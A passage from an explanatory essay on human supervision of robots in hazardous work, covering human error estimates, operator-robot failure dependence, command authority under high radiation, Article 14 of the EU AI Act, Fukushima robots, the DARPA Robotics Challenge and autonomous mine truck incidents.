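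That assumption is mainly about good intentions, which are seldom the problem with a drum-store operator. The condition about information and controls is harder to meet. A pilot sits in the aircraft, often next to a second pilot, but the robot's operator sees the store through the robot's camera and may have three other robots to look after.

A robot's safety argument may include the claim that the operator will stop any unsafe move the robot starts. The operator is then a safety component, like the scanner or the brakes, and somebody has to show how often the operator fails to stop such a move. They also have to show that whatever misled the robot won't mislead the operator too.

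### Putting a number on human error

Human reliability analysis estimates how likely a person is to fail at a task. *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) identifies the first formal method as THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. Alan Swain of Sandia Laboratories presented it in 1962, when his group was studying the assembly of American nuclear weapons, and later adapted it to nuclear power stations. The *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) was a draft for comment, and the final version followed in 1983.

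Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the American nuclear regulator, explain how to estimate the probability that human error will make a job fail. The analyst splits the job into steps and looks up a typical error probability for each one. They multiply that probability by up to 10 for stress or inexperience, and raise it if an earlier error makes this one more likely. They then add up the probabilities of all the ways the job can fail.

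Suppose the operator has to notice a pallet and then press the stop button, with basic error probabilities of 0.01 and 0.003 (invented figures). A factor of 5 for stress raises these to 0.05 and 0.015. The operator fails by missing the pallet, or by noticing it and pressing the wrong control:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.015 ≈ 0.064

That is about one failure in 16.

HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, is quicker. Jerry Williams proposed it in 1985. The analyst picks one of nine types of task, each with a basic error probability, and then decides which of 38 "error-producing conditions" apply. Each condition has a maximum multiplier, m, and the analyst judges what proportion of the full effect, p, is present. Each condition multiplies the basic probability by:

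(m − 1) × p + 1

*Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) gives maximum multipliers of about 11 for time pressure and 4 for distraction. HEART's basic error probability for a quick, routine task is 0.02. If an analyst judges that the drum-store operator faces 20% of the full time pressure and 50% of the full distraction, the multipliers are 3 and 2.5, and the error probability rises to 0.15. A colleague who put the time pressure at 50% would get 0.30 for the same operator.

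### How uncertain the numbers are

THERP gives each probability an error factor. Dividing and multiplying the middle estimate by this factor gives the plausible range. With an error factor of 5, an estimate of 0.05 could mean anything from 1 failure in 100 to 1 in 4. Kelly and Boring put ordinary performance between 1 error in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and poor performance at 1 in 10 or worse. They warn that regulation tempts people to push the estimates unrealistically low.

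Bell and Williams searched about 25,000 papers and other sources for evidence on HEART's multipliers and found 180 papers they could use. They judged 32 of the 38 conditions fit for purpose, but these include conditions for which they found nothing new to contradict the original figure. Williams was also reviewing his own method. They raised the multiplier for inconsistent displays and procedures from 1.2 to 3, a change that matters for robots. A site would risk this kind of error if the robot's screen and the written instructions used different names for the same mode.

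The review left out studies that measured only reaction time because they don't count errors. But an operator who has four seconds to stop a robot also fails by pressing the right button two seconds too late.

Few studies compare the predictions with real performance. An analysis for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) checked predictions from a simplified version of THERP against operators' results on requalification examinations. On average, the predictions were off by a factor of two. They had little or no bias when the predicted probability of error was small but considerable bias when it was large, as it would be for an operator who misses one unsafe move in 10.

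Some researchers object to estimating human error rates at all. *State of science evolving perspectives on human error*, a 2021 review, argues that safety research has to move beyond individual error to the failure of whole systems. Boring's account partly answers this objection, since human reliability analysis generally treats an error as the product of a situation rather than a personal failing. The estimates are probably most useful for comparing designs. If a clearer display halves the estimated error rate, that comparison may hold even when both estimates are wrong by the same factor.

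### When the robot and the operator fail together

Suppose the robot starts an unsafe move on 1 mission in 1,000, and the operator misses 1 such move in 10. If the two failures are independent, nobody stops an unsafe move on 1 mission in 10,000:

1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000

Now suppose the robot makes its unsafe moves when smoke interferes with its scanner. The same smoke hides the aisle from the camera, so the operator misses half of them. The figure is then 1 in 2,000, five times worse, although the robot starts no more unsafe moves than before and the operator performs as well as ever in clear air.

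The calculation should use the operator's miss rate on the missions where the robot goes wrong, which may be very different from the average. If 1 mission in 100 is smoky and a site plants its test hazards evenly across all missions, operators will miss 10.4% of the hazards. That is so close to 10% that the site would have no reason to suspect a problem.

The distinction also affects where to spend money. If half of the robot's unsafe moves happen in smoke, the operator misses 30% of them overall. Training that halves the misses in clear air lowers the overall rate to 27.5%, while a thermal camera that halves the misses in smoke lowers it to 17.5%.

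THERP accounts for shared causes with five levels of dependence between one human action and the next. In the table, k is the probability that the second action fails when it is independent of the first. Applying these levels to a robot's action followed by a person's is only an analogy, but it gives an idea of the range.

| Dependence | Formula for the second failure | Operator misses, if k is 1 in 10 | Unstopped unsafe moves |
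|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 10% | 1 mission in 10,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 14.5% | 1 in 6,900 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 22.9% | 1 in 4,400 |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 55% | 1 in 1,800 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

The smoke example comes close to high dependence. However, *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) points out that the formulas never had a documented technical basis. The handbook recommended revising them, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than 40 years.

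Yang and Park tried to estimate dependence from the mistakes of students starting up a simulated reactor. They expressed it as a percentage, with THERP's "high" level equal to 50%. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from about 20% to 100%. These results are preliminary, and each is based on 12 to 16 trials, with only one or two in which the student failed both actions. The calculation also assumes that, without any influence from earlier errors, a student would fail an action 1 time in 1,000. If the true figure were 1 in 10, the 20% estimate would drop to about 11%.

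Assigning a level of dependence doesn't identify its cause. With a newer NRC model, published in 2021, analysts examine how the failure of one action changes the circumstances of the next. For the drum store, they would list everything the robot and the operator share, such as the lighting, the camera, the map and the wireless link.

The robot's alarms belong on that list. An operator supervising several robots will mostly watch the one that raises an alarm. If the scanner misses a pallet, there is no alarm, so the operator is probably watching another robot. A fixed camera on its own network would remove some of this dependence. A smoke detector could stop the robot before either the robot or the operator had to judge what was in the aisle.

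### People in a formal model

Unlike error probabilities, model checking can reveal whether a single slip can defeat the design, if the model includes the person. Matthew Bolton, Ellen Bass and Radu Siminiceanu reviewed ways to do this in 2013. One approach uses a task model, which breaks a person's goal into activities and then into single actions, with conditions for starting, repeating and finishing each activity. The analyst combines this with models of the machine, its display and its surroundings, and runs the model checker on the combined model.

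The task model describes only what people are supposed to do, so Bolton and his colleagues added erroneous actions, such as skipping a step, repeating it or doing it at the wrong time. They limited the number of errors in a run to keep the search manageable. If an operator can do each step of a four-step procedure correctly, skip it or do it twice, there are 3⁴ = 81 versions of the procedure, but only 33 contain at most two errors.

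A handover between the robot and its operator shows what such a search can find. Suppose one button passes control in both directions. The operator presses it to take over, but the picture lags by a second and the screen still shows the robot in control. The operator presses again, which gives control back to the robot. The operator now believes they are steering and may not notice for several seconds that the joystick does nothing. A model checker that allows one repeated action would find this sequence if the requirement were:

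□(operator_believes_in_control → operator_in_control)

The model also needs a rule for how the operator forms that belief, for instance from the last press of the button. One fix is to use separate buttons for taking control and returning it, so that pressing the same button again changes nothing.

A handover must also never leave the robot moving with nobody in charge:

□(robot_in_control ∨ operator_in_control ∨ stopped)

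A robot that gives up control as soon as it has sent its request breaks this rule if the message gets lost. It should keep control, or stop, until the operator confirms. In 2015, Bolton extended the approach to spoken procedures by using the model checker to insert misunderstandings. A site could check the radio calls between the operator and a colleague entering the store in this way.

These models contain only the kinds of error that somebody put in, and they can't establish how often people make those errors. An analyst can add the rule "in smoke, the operator may see nothing" and find out what follows, but only an experiment can show how thick the smoke has to be. The models also don't capture the way a good operator improvises, for example by recognising from a change in the sound of the motors that a wheel is slipping.

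Another approach is to assume nothing about the operator. Abeywickrama and colleagues model their inspection robot's operator only as a source of commands, and require the robot's safety wrapper to block those commands when radiation is high. A proof of this requirement holds however badly the operator behaves, but it doesn't show that blocking the commands is a good idea.

### Who has the last word?

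In that design, the robot obeys its operator only in Patrol mode. The radiation level sets the mode, so whether the operator has control depends on the detector's reading.

Suppose the robot measures critical radiation just before its last waypoint. The operator has had three false alarms that month, sees nothing unusual on the camera, and orders the robot forward to finish the patrol, but this time the reading is correct. If the robot obeyed, its electronics might fail further down the aisle, and the person sent to fetch it would receive a higher dose. In this case the robot should clearly ignore the order. A camera doesn't show radiation, and an operator who wants to finish the job is badly placed to judge whether an alarm is false.

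Now suppose radioactive dust has settled on the detector, so it reads "critical" everywhere. Fixed monitors in the store show normal levels. The operator can see both sets of readings and so has better information than the robot. The operator works out what has happened and orders the robot to back out, but it does not respond to the order and stays in the aisle until somebody goes in to collect it.

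False readings from a single sensor had much worse consequences in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The readings caused software to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The pilots could counter the software for a time, whereas the drum-store operator could do nothing.

Conversely, if the detector reads too low, the robot stays in Patrol mode and keeps obeying an operator who can't see the danger either.

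The published design leaves some of this unsettled. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe Emergency Retrieval as halting in place, but call it "immediate withdrawal" in their discussion. If the robot withdrew by itself, the dusty detector would matter much less. The robot is still moving in Caution mode, and the paper makes no explicit exception for a command to stop. Without that exception, an operator who saw a colleague step into the aisle would need a separate emergency stop that bypasses the wrapper.

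Much of the conflict disappears if authority depends on the command as well as the mode. The table gives one possible division of authority for when the radiation reading is high.

| Command | If the operator is wrong | If the robot wrongly ignores it | Reasonable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | The robot stands in a bad place | The robot may hit someone | Always obey |
| Go back slowly the way it came | The robot may spread contamination | Someone has to fetch it | Obey if a second detector supports the operator |
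| Go on, or speed up | The robot may fail further inside | The patrol stays unfinished | Refuse |

The rule for going back depends on a second detector that doesn't share the first one's faults. If two identical detectors are mounted side by side, dust could cause the same fault in both.

### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act would give the operator more power than this design does. In the text the EU adopted in 2024, developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

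- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar

The act also requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It doesn't bind a British nuclear site, and the 2026 amendments may have changed its wording, but it would still expose problems if used as a checklist. A robot that ignored a stop command in Caution mode would fail the last item, though "appropriate and proportionate" probably allows a robot to refuse an order to drive further into high radiation.

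Article 14 doesn't set a success rate for operators, so a developer could provide a stop button, a manual and a warning about over-reliance without anyone measuring how often operators catch unsafe moves.

### Oversight in name only

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that the phrase "human in the loop" often suggests safety without any explanation of what the human does. The title compares this to greenwashing. The paper draws on Ben Green, who wrote in 2022 that policies requiring human oversight let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the harm.

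Some protections in the EU's data protection regulation apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a company can avoid them by giving a person a nominal role. Wilson and colleagues also cite a review of more than 100 studies by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The losses were in tasks that involved making decisions.

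Supporters of human oversight have some good replies, at least for robots. Wilson and colleagues accept that a supervised robot has a real loop, because information comes back from its sensors and commands go out to its motors. They criticise systems that produce decisions, such as software that assesses people. The people running a nuclear site need to know whether the robot is safer with an operator than without one, even if some perfect division of the work would be safer still. Vaccaro's comparison addresses a different question. The operator's mistakes also differ in seriousness, since an unnecessary stop usually wastes a few minutes, while a missed hazard may injure someone.

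The criticism does apply to an operator who can't see the hazard or can't act in time. Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what people can see, when they can intervene, and whether intervening has any effect. A site can answer all three questions by planting hazards in a mock-up, including some in smoke, and counting how many of them the operators stop.

### Who takes the blame

When supervision fails, investigators may focus on the person who was supposed to be watching. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her 2019 account, the nearest human absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it, even if that human had little control over what happened. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of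 Air France flight 447 in 2009.

The legal outcome of the Tempe crash fits this pattern. Prosecutors found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

The operator sometimes deserves part of the blame, as the distracted operator in Tempe did. This is consistent with Elish's argument, which is about blame out of proportion to control. But it makes the pattern she describes harder to confirm, since people can disagree about how much control an operator had.

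Edmond Awad and colleagues asked participants to judge imagined crashes of cars in which a person and a machine shared control. When only one of them made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the person or the machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. Failures of supervision usually involve two mistakes, because the robot goes wrong and the operator doesn't catch it, so the experiment supports Elish's argument in the cases where it matters most.

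The law can assign responsibility before anything goes wrong. British nuclear law holds the site's licensee accountable for safety. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat generally can't be prosecuted for the way an authorised car drives itself. The company behind the system is responsible for the driving until the car has signalled for the person to take over and they have had time to do so.

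A site could divide responsibility for the drum-store robot in the same way. The operator would be responsible for being at the screen and responding to alarms within a stated time, and the licensee for making sure that a person at that screen could see the hazard and stop the robot. If trials had shown that trained operators miss half of the robot's unsafe moves in smoke, and the site still let it patrol in smoke, the licensee would be responsible when an operator missed one.

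## Whether sending a robot lowers the total risk to people

A licensee that answers for a robot's failures also has to show that using the robot makes people safer overall. Upkeep, rescues and complacency, which participants raised at Luckcuck and Farrell's nuclear workshops, all count against it. The licensee has to subtract these dangers from the danger the robot removes:

net reduction in risk = risk removed from workers − (installation + maintenance + decontamination + rescue + risk to bystanders)

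Complacency increases the other terms, so it has no term of its own. For example, a worker who assumes the robot will always stop is more likely to step in front of it.

### A year in the drum store

Suppose staff enter the drum store 50 times a year and receive 2 millisieverts (mSv) on each visit. Their collective dose, the sum of everyone's individual doses, is 100 person-mSv. A robot then takes over all 50 inspections. Maintaining and decontaminating it exposes staff to 0.3 mSv per mission. On 1 mission in 20, somebody has to go in and rescue it, which takes longer than an inspection and gives that person 6 mSv. With these invented figures, the yearly dose is:

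50 × (0.3 + 6 × 1/20) = 30 person-mSv

The robot saves 70 person-mSv a year. The saving disappears when 0.3 + 6p = 2, where p is the share of missions that end in a rescue. That gives p ≈ 0.28, or about 14 rescues in 50 missions.

A robot that needed rescuing that often would be very unreliable, so the margin looks comfortable, but other assumptions can also change.

| Change to the example | Dose with the robot (person-mSv) | Saving (person-mSv) |
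|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 70 |
| 1 mission in 5 ends in a rescue | 75 | 25 |
| Installation adds 20 person-mSv in the first year | 50 | 50 |
| The robot makes 150 inspections a year instead of 50 | 90 | 10 |
| All three changes | 245 | −145 |

The third change is that a site will probably order more inspections once they no longer require a person to enter. Each one brings some maintenance and some chance of a rescue. The extra inspections may still be worthwhile if they find leaks earlier, but a comparison per mission would overstate how much the robot reduces risk.

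A lower total dose can also mean a higher dose for one person. The rescuer receives three times the dose an inspector received on a single visit, and anyone who did four rescues in a year would exceed the British annual limit of 20 mSv. The real rescue dose may also be higher than the average, because robots are more likely to fail where the radiation is strongest or the floor is worst. A second robot that could tow the first one out would help with both problems.

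Comparing radiation with collisions requires a common unit. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice most countries follow, puts the risk of serious cancer for adult workers at about 4% per sievert. It assumes that the risk is proportional to the dose, even at small doses. On that basis, saving 70 person-mSv prevents about 0.003 cancers a year, or one every 350 years. A robot with a yearly chance of about 1 in 350 of killing someone in an aisle would therefore cancel the benefit. By the 3/n rule, showing that the chance is lower than that would take more than 1,000 robot-years without a death. This is another reason to keep people out of the aisles during patrols.

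### Fukushima Daiichi

Fuel melted in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan after the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), has been sending robots into the buildings ever since and has lost several.

One of the first robots lost was Quince, a Japanese tracked robot that got stuck in the No. 2 reactor building in October 2011 when its communication cable snagged. American robots disappeared as well. Fortune (2013) reported that people then had to do some of the most dangerous work. A local councillor told the magazine that untrained casual labourers had scooped up highly radioactive water with dustpans, dashing in and out to limit their exposure. This is one man's account, but it shows how a robot's failure can endanger people even if nobody tries to rescue it.

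Later robots had to reach the reactors' containment vessels through narrow pipes. In April 2015, a 60-centimetre robot that could change shape to fit through them got stuck after about 10 metres, and TEPCO abandoned it, according to Defense One's *These Robots Are Stranded Inside a Nuclear Disaster* (2015). In 2017, a scorpion-shaped robot stopped 3 metres short of the grating where it was supposed to look for melted fuel, BloombergNEF reported. TEPCO's *Fuel Removal from Unit 4 Spent Fuel Pool* gives the 2017 robot's size as about 59 by 9 by 9 centimetres, which leaves little room for spare motors or thick shielding.

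Radiation damages electronics, but some robots at Fukushima failed mechanically. Quince's cable snagged, and another robot got stuck in 2015. TechRadar's *The robots of Fukushima have 'died'* counts five lost robots and attributes their loss to radiation destroying their wiring. By leaving robots behind, TEPCO spared workers the radiation dose they would have received retrieving them. However, the inspection remained unfinished, and an abandoned robot can block the way for the next one.

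In the best-known recent failure, TEPCO halted its first attempt to retrieve melted fuel in August 2024 because workers had made a mistake in the order of the pipes that push the device forward. TEPCO later acknowledged that it hadn't checked the order itself. It tried again in September, but the cameras stopped sending pictures and workers had to replace them. Each such mistake or breakdown means more work for people in a radioactive building, so it should be counted in the total risk.

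Operators controlled these machines remotely, so they had no decision-making program for AJPF to check. Certification could have required tests of how much radiation the electronics tolerate, but it couldn't have revealed every gap or obstacle inside a wrecked reactor. The pipe mistake would have been the easiest to prevent. A second person could have checked the order of the pipes, or the designers could have made them fit together in only one way.

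TEPCO retrieved its first sample in November 2024. It began a second attempt the following April (ABC News, *Robot starts 2nd mission to retrieve debris*). The two missions brought out about 0.9 grams (Jiji Press, *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor*, 2026). About 880 tons of hazardous material remain (Japan Today, *Robot arm unveiled for Fukushima debris removal*, 2026), so TEPCO has removed roughly a billionth of it. Full-scale removal will not start before 2037.

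On 2 October 2026, TEPCO began inserting a much larger device, a remote-controlled arm 22 metres long that weighs about 4.6 tons, into the No. 2 reactor. Operators will use high-pressure water to cut away rails and cables that block its path, then collect images and three-dimensional data. Jiji Press expects the arm to start removing debris, probably a few grams, in 2027.

### What nuclear robots have saved so far

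A remote-controlled crane at the same reactor shows the benefit more clearly. It lifts fuel out of the storage pool on the fifth floor, where radiation reaches 3 to 5 mSv an hour, according to Jiji Press' *N-Fuel Removal from Fukushima No. 2 Reactor Pool Begins* (2026). A worker in the worst spots would receive 20 mSv in four to seven hours. The pool held 587 spent fuel assemblies and 28 unused ones when the work began in June 2026. By mid-August, TEPCO had removed all the unused assemblies and seven of the spent ones, according to Japan Times' *Tepco begins removal of radioactive spent fuel from Fukushima No. 2 reactor* (2026).

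Multiplying the dose rate by the hours of work would still not give the dose saved, because without the crane TEPCO would probably have used shielding, short shifts or a different method, and because people had to install the crane and must maintain it. TEPCO does not appear to have published a figure that accounts for all this, and there does not appear to be one for the robot trials at Sellafield in 2025 and 2026 either. It is therefore plausible, but not confirmed by measurement, that these robots reduce the total dose to people by keeping them away from strong radiation.

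Sites could measure the reduction in dose fairly easily because radiation workers already wear dosimeters. The sites would need to record the doses from the last year of manual work, then every dose connected with the robot, including those from installation, battery changes, decontamination and rescues. They would also have to count the missions that ended early and left a person to finish the job.

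### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

Fukushima's early losses helped inspire the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition run by the American military's research agency. In the June 2015 finals, robots had up to an hour to drive a car, get out, open a door, turn a valve, cut through a wall, cross rubble and climb stairs. Their operators sat out of sight and often had only a poor connection.

Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, collected the teams' own explanations of what went wrong. Each of the top six teams had at least one major operator error, which led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. The paper attributes "a large fraction" of errors to operators but gives no percentage. It relies on voluntary reports, and members of one of the competing teams, WPI-CMU, wrote it. It is good evidence that operator errors were common,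 but it can't establish what share of the failures they caused.

The reports also describe other kinds of failure:

| Where the failure lay | What happened |
|---|---|
| Decisions | One robot lost its connection while driving and crashed the car, although its developers could have programmed it to stop |
| Perception | One robot misjudged the height of the ground by 4 centimetres and fell |
| Hardware | Forearm motors overheated and shut down, and one team's robot ran for only hours or days between failures |
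| Software bugs | Three teams had bugs that extensive testing in simulation and on replicas of the course had missed |
| Human procedures | Operators made mistakes when they tried to finish quickly |

Atkeson and colleagues doubt that formal methods would have helped much. They list physical effects they had modelled incorrectly, including bending parts, variable delays, and friction that varied with dust and leaking oil. This is a strong objection to any claim that a proof could have kept the robots upright. It is weaker for the car crash, because model checking the rule "if the connection is lost, the car eventually stops" would have found the missing plan, provided somebody had thought of the rule.

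WPI-CMU had more success with a simple safeguard. Its software estimated the forces between the robot and its surroundings, and froze the robot when it began to push itself over. This gave the operator time to work out a recovery, and it prevented several falls in practice and in the competition. In one case, the software stopped the robot when it was pushing against the wall during the drilling task, so the operator didn't have to notice the danger in time.

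The team also deliberately worked slowly. It finished its first run about 30 seconds before the hour was up, and its robot didn't fall on either day. According to the paper, hurrying led operators into mistakes, but speed didn't make the robots unstable. A drum-store patrol has no deadline unless the site sets one.

The most important finding for net risk is that many robots needed people to pick them up or free them. Atkeson and colleagues call this unacceptable in a real disaster. They believe only two of the teams that attempted every task would have got through both days without such help. Maintenance was also dangerous. Atkeson's team needed two emergency stops and rubber gloves before they could touch their own robot, because it ran on 480 volts.

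Legged robots have improved a great deal since 2015, so the number of falls is weak evidence about current machines. The operators' mistakes are a better guide, particularly because these operators had practised for months.

### Autonomous mine trucks

Mines have far more experience with autonomous machines than nuclear sites do. Driverless trucks have hauled ore commercially since 2008, and Canadian Mining Journal's *Mining giant Komatsu reaches 1,000th autonomous haul truck* reports that one manufacturer alone has now put 1,000 into service. These trucks could remove a considerable danger. Powered haulage, which includes locomotives, loaders and other vehicles as well as trucks, accounted for 13 of the 33 deaths in American mines in 2025, according to KGUN 9's *U.S. Department of Labor reports fatality at Morenci mine*.

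*Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023), a report funded by the American institute for occupational safety, gives the most thorough account of the safety of driverless mining trucks. According to company figures in the report, truck incidents at BHP's Jimblebar mine in Western Australia fell from 590 to 51 per million hours over the four years in which the mine introduced driverless trucks. Rio Tinto recorded 0.27 near misses per million truck hours at its autonomous sites, compared with 2.76 at its other sites.

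Neither comparison isolates the effect of automation. Jimblebar was a new mine, and its incident rate might have fallen anyway as staff gained experience. Most of Rio Tinto's autonomous sites are in Australia, so they may differ from the others in training, roads or reporting.

*From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) compared the two kinds of truck directly and found a much smaller difference. It analysed 998 incidents at one mine in Western Australia. Over a similar period, trucks with drivers averaged 968 incidents per million hours and driverless trucks averaged 866, about 11% fewer. The mine seems to be Jimblebar, so the two sets of figures probably count incidents or hours differently. The fall of more than 90% is best quoted together with the 11%.

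Even 11% may understate the benefit to people, because a driverless truck has nobody in its cab. In January 2018, lightning struck an autonomous truck in Western Australia. A tyre exploded and damaged the cab, where a driver would have been sitting. The regulator recorded this as a potentially serious incident, but Haight and Burgess-Limerick suggest that automation had prevented one.

### The accidents that changed

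Pascoe and colleagues found that the most frequent hazard for trucks with drivers was the driver's lack of awareness. For driverless trucks, it was the condition of the road, including objects on it. These trucks couldn't detect a wet road and slow down as a driver would, so they relied on people to set lower speed limits. They also couldn't distinguish a tumbleweed from a vehicle, and sometimes braked so hard for harmless objects that they slid out of their lane.

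Haight and Burgess-Limerick also examined the Western Australian regulator's database from January 2010 to May 2021, which contains 53 incidents involving autonomous trucks. In 18 of them, a vehicle with a driver entered the path of an autonomous truck, and seven of these ended in a collision. Another ten involved a loss of traction on wet roads, and a further ten came from mechanical or electrical faults. The database gives no operating hours, so it can't be used to calculate incident rates.

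The first collision in the table below is also the subject of WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*. The last case involved a bulldozer rather than a truck.

| What happened | Where the failure lay | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| An autonomous truck turned into the path of a water cart at an intersection that was in the control system but had no signs on the ground | Human procedures | Opening a new road to trucks only after staff have marked it |
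| Trucks slid on wet roads | Perception | A sensor for wet surfaces, or speed limits set before staff water the road |
| A truck reversed into a parked truck after its Wi-Fi connection returned | Probably decisions | Model checking of restarts after a lost connection |
| Two stopped trucks moved off as workers were boarding them | Decisions and human procedures | A lock that keeps a stopped truck from restarting |
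| A semi-autonomous bulldozer reversed into an excavator | Supervision, with no collision avoidance working | An independent guard |

A certificate for the truck alone would not have prevented the water cart collision, because the danger came from how the mine had changed its roads. The truck braked, but at about 40 kilometres an hour it had too little room to stop. A display in the water cart showed the truck's intended path, but the driver wasn't fully aware of that path. Displays contributed to several other incidents. In one, a driver lost track of an approaching truck while looking down at the screen meant to help him avoid it.

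The bulldozer accident in New South Wales in 2019 shows how little a supervisor may see. A trainee supervising three machines was trying to find a fault in one of them. The main screen showed that machine, while the others appeared only in small pictures at the side. Another bulldozer reversed into an occupied excavator and kept pushing toward its programmed position for about 14 seconds. The excavator operator wasn't hurt. Better training might have helped the supervisor, but a guard that stopped the bulldozer on contact would have been more reliable.

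Complacency appears in the database too, although it is hard to prove. In 2018, a light vehicle drove straight through an intersection and passed within 10 metres of an autonomous truck that had braked for it. Haight and Burgess-Limerick think the driver probably trusted the truck to stop, but it might not have been able to on a wet road.

### When the rescue creates the danger

The two trucks that moved off in December 2019 are the clearest example of the rescue problem raised at the nuclear workshops. According to AMSJ's *Near miss following unplanned movement of autonomous haul trucks*, a trailer providing wireless coverage failed, and the trucks stopped as designed. The mine sent two workers to drive them away. As the first worker entered one cab, the truck moved forward, and he braked and switched it to manual. As the second worker was about to board the other truck, it sounded its horn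 and drove off, and he stepped out of the way.

The trucks had stopped in "exception" mode, which is temporary, instead of the "suspended" mode that makes them safe to approach. The system projected a safety zone around each of the workers' vehicles, and these zones kept the trucks stopped. When the workers switched their vehicles off in the system, the zones disappeared and the trucks started moving again. Nothing had malfunctioned after the initial loss of coverage, so a proof that the software followed its specification could have succeeded. A model that included people approaching a stopped truck might have exposed the danger, if the requirement had been that the truck stay still until those people released it.

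A returning connection can be dangerous for the same reason. Australia's Mining Monthly describes a case in Queensland in which an excavator operator left his cab during a communication failure. He was on his way back when the connection returned, and an autonomous truck reversed into the excavator. He wasn't injured.

The drum-store robot needs a rule for the same situation. If its connection returns before anyone has entered the store, the operator can drive it out, and no colleague has to receive 6 mSv rescuing it. Once somebody is inside, the robot should stay switched off until that person releases it, even if it could get out by itself.
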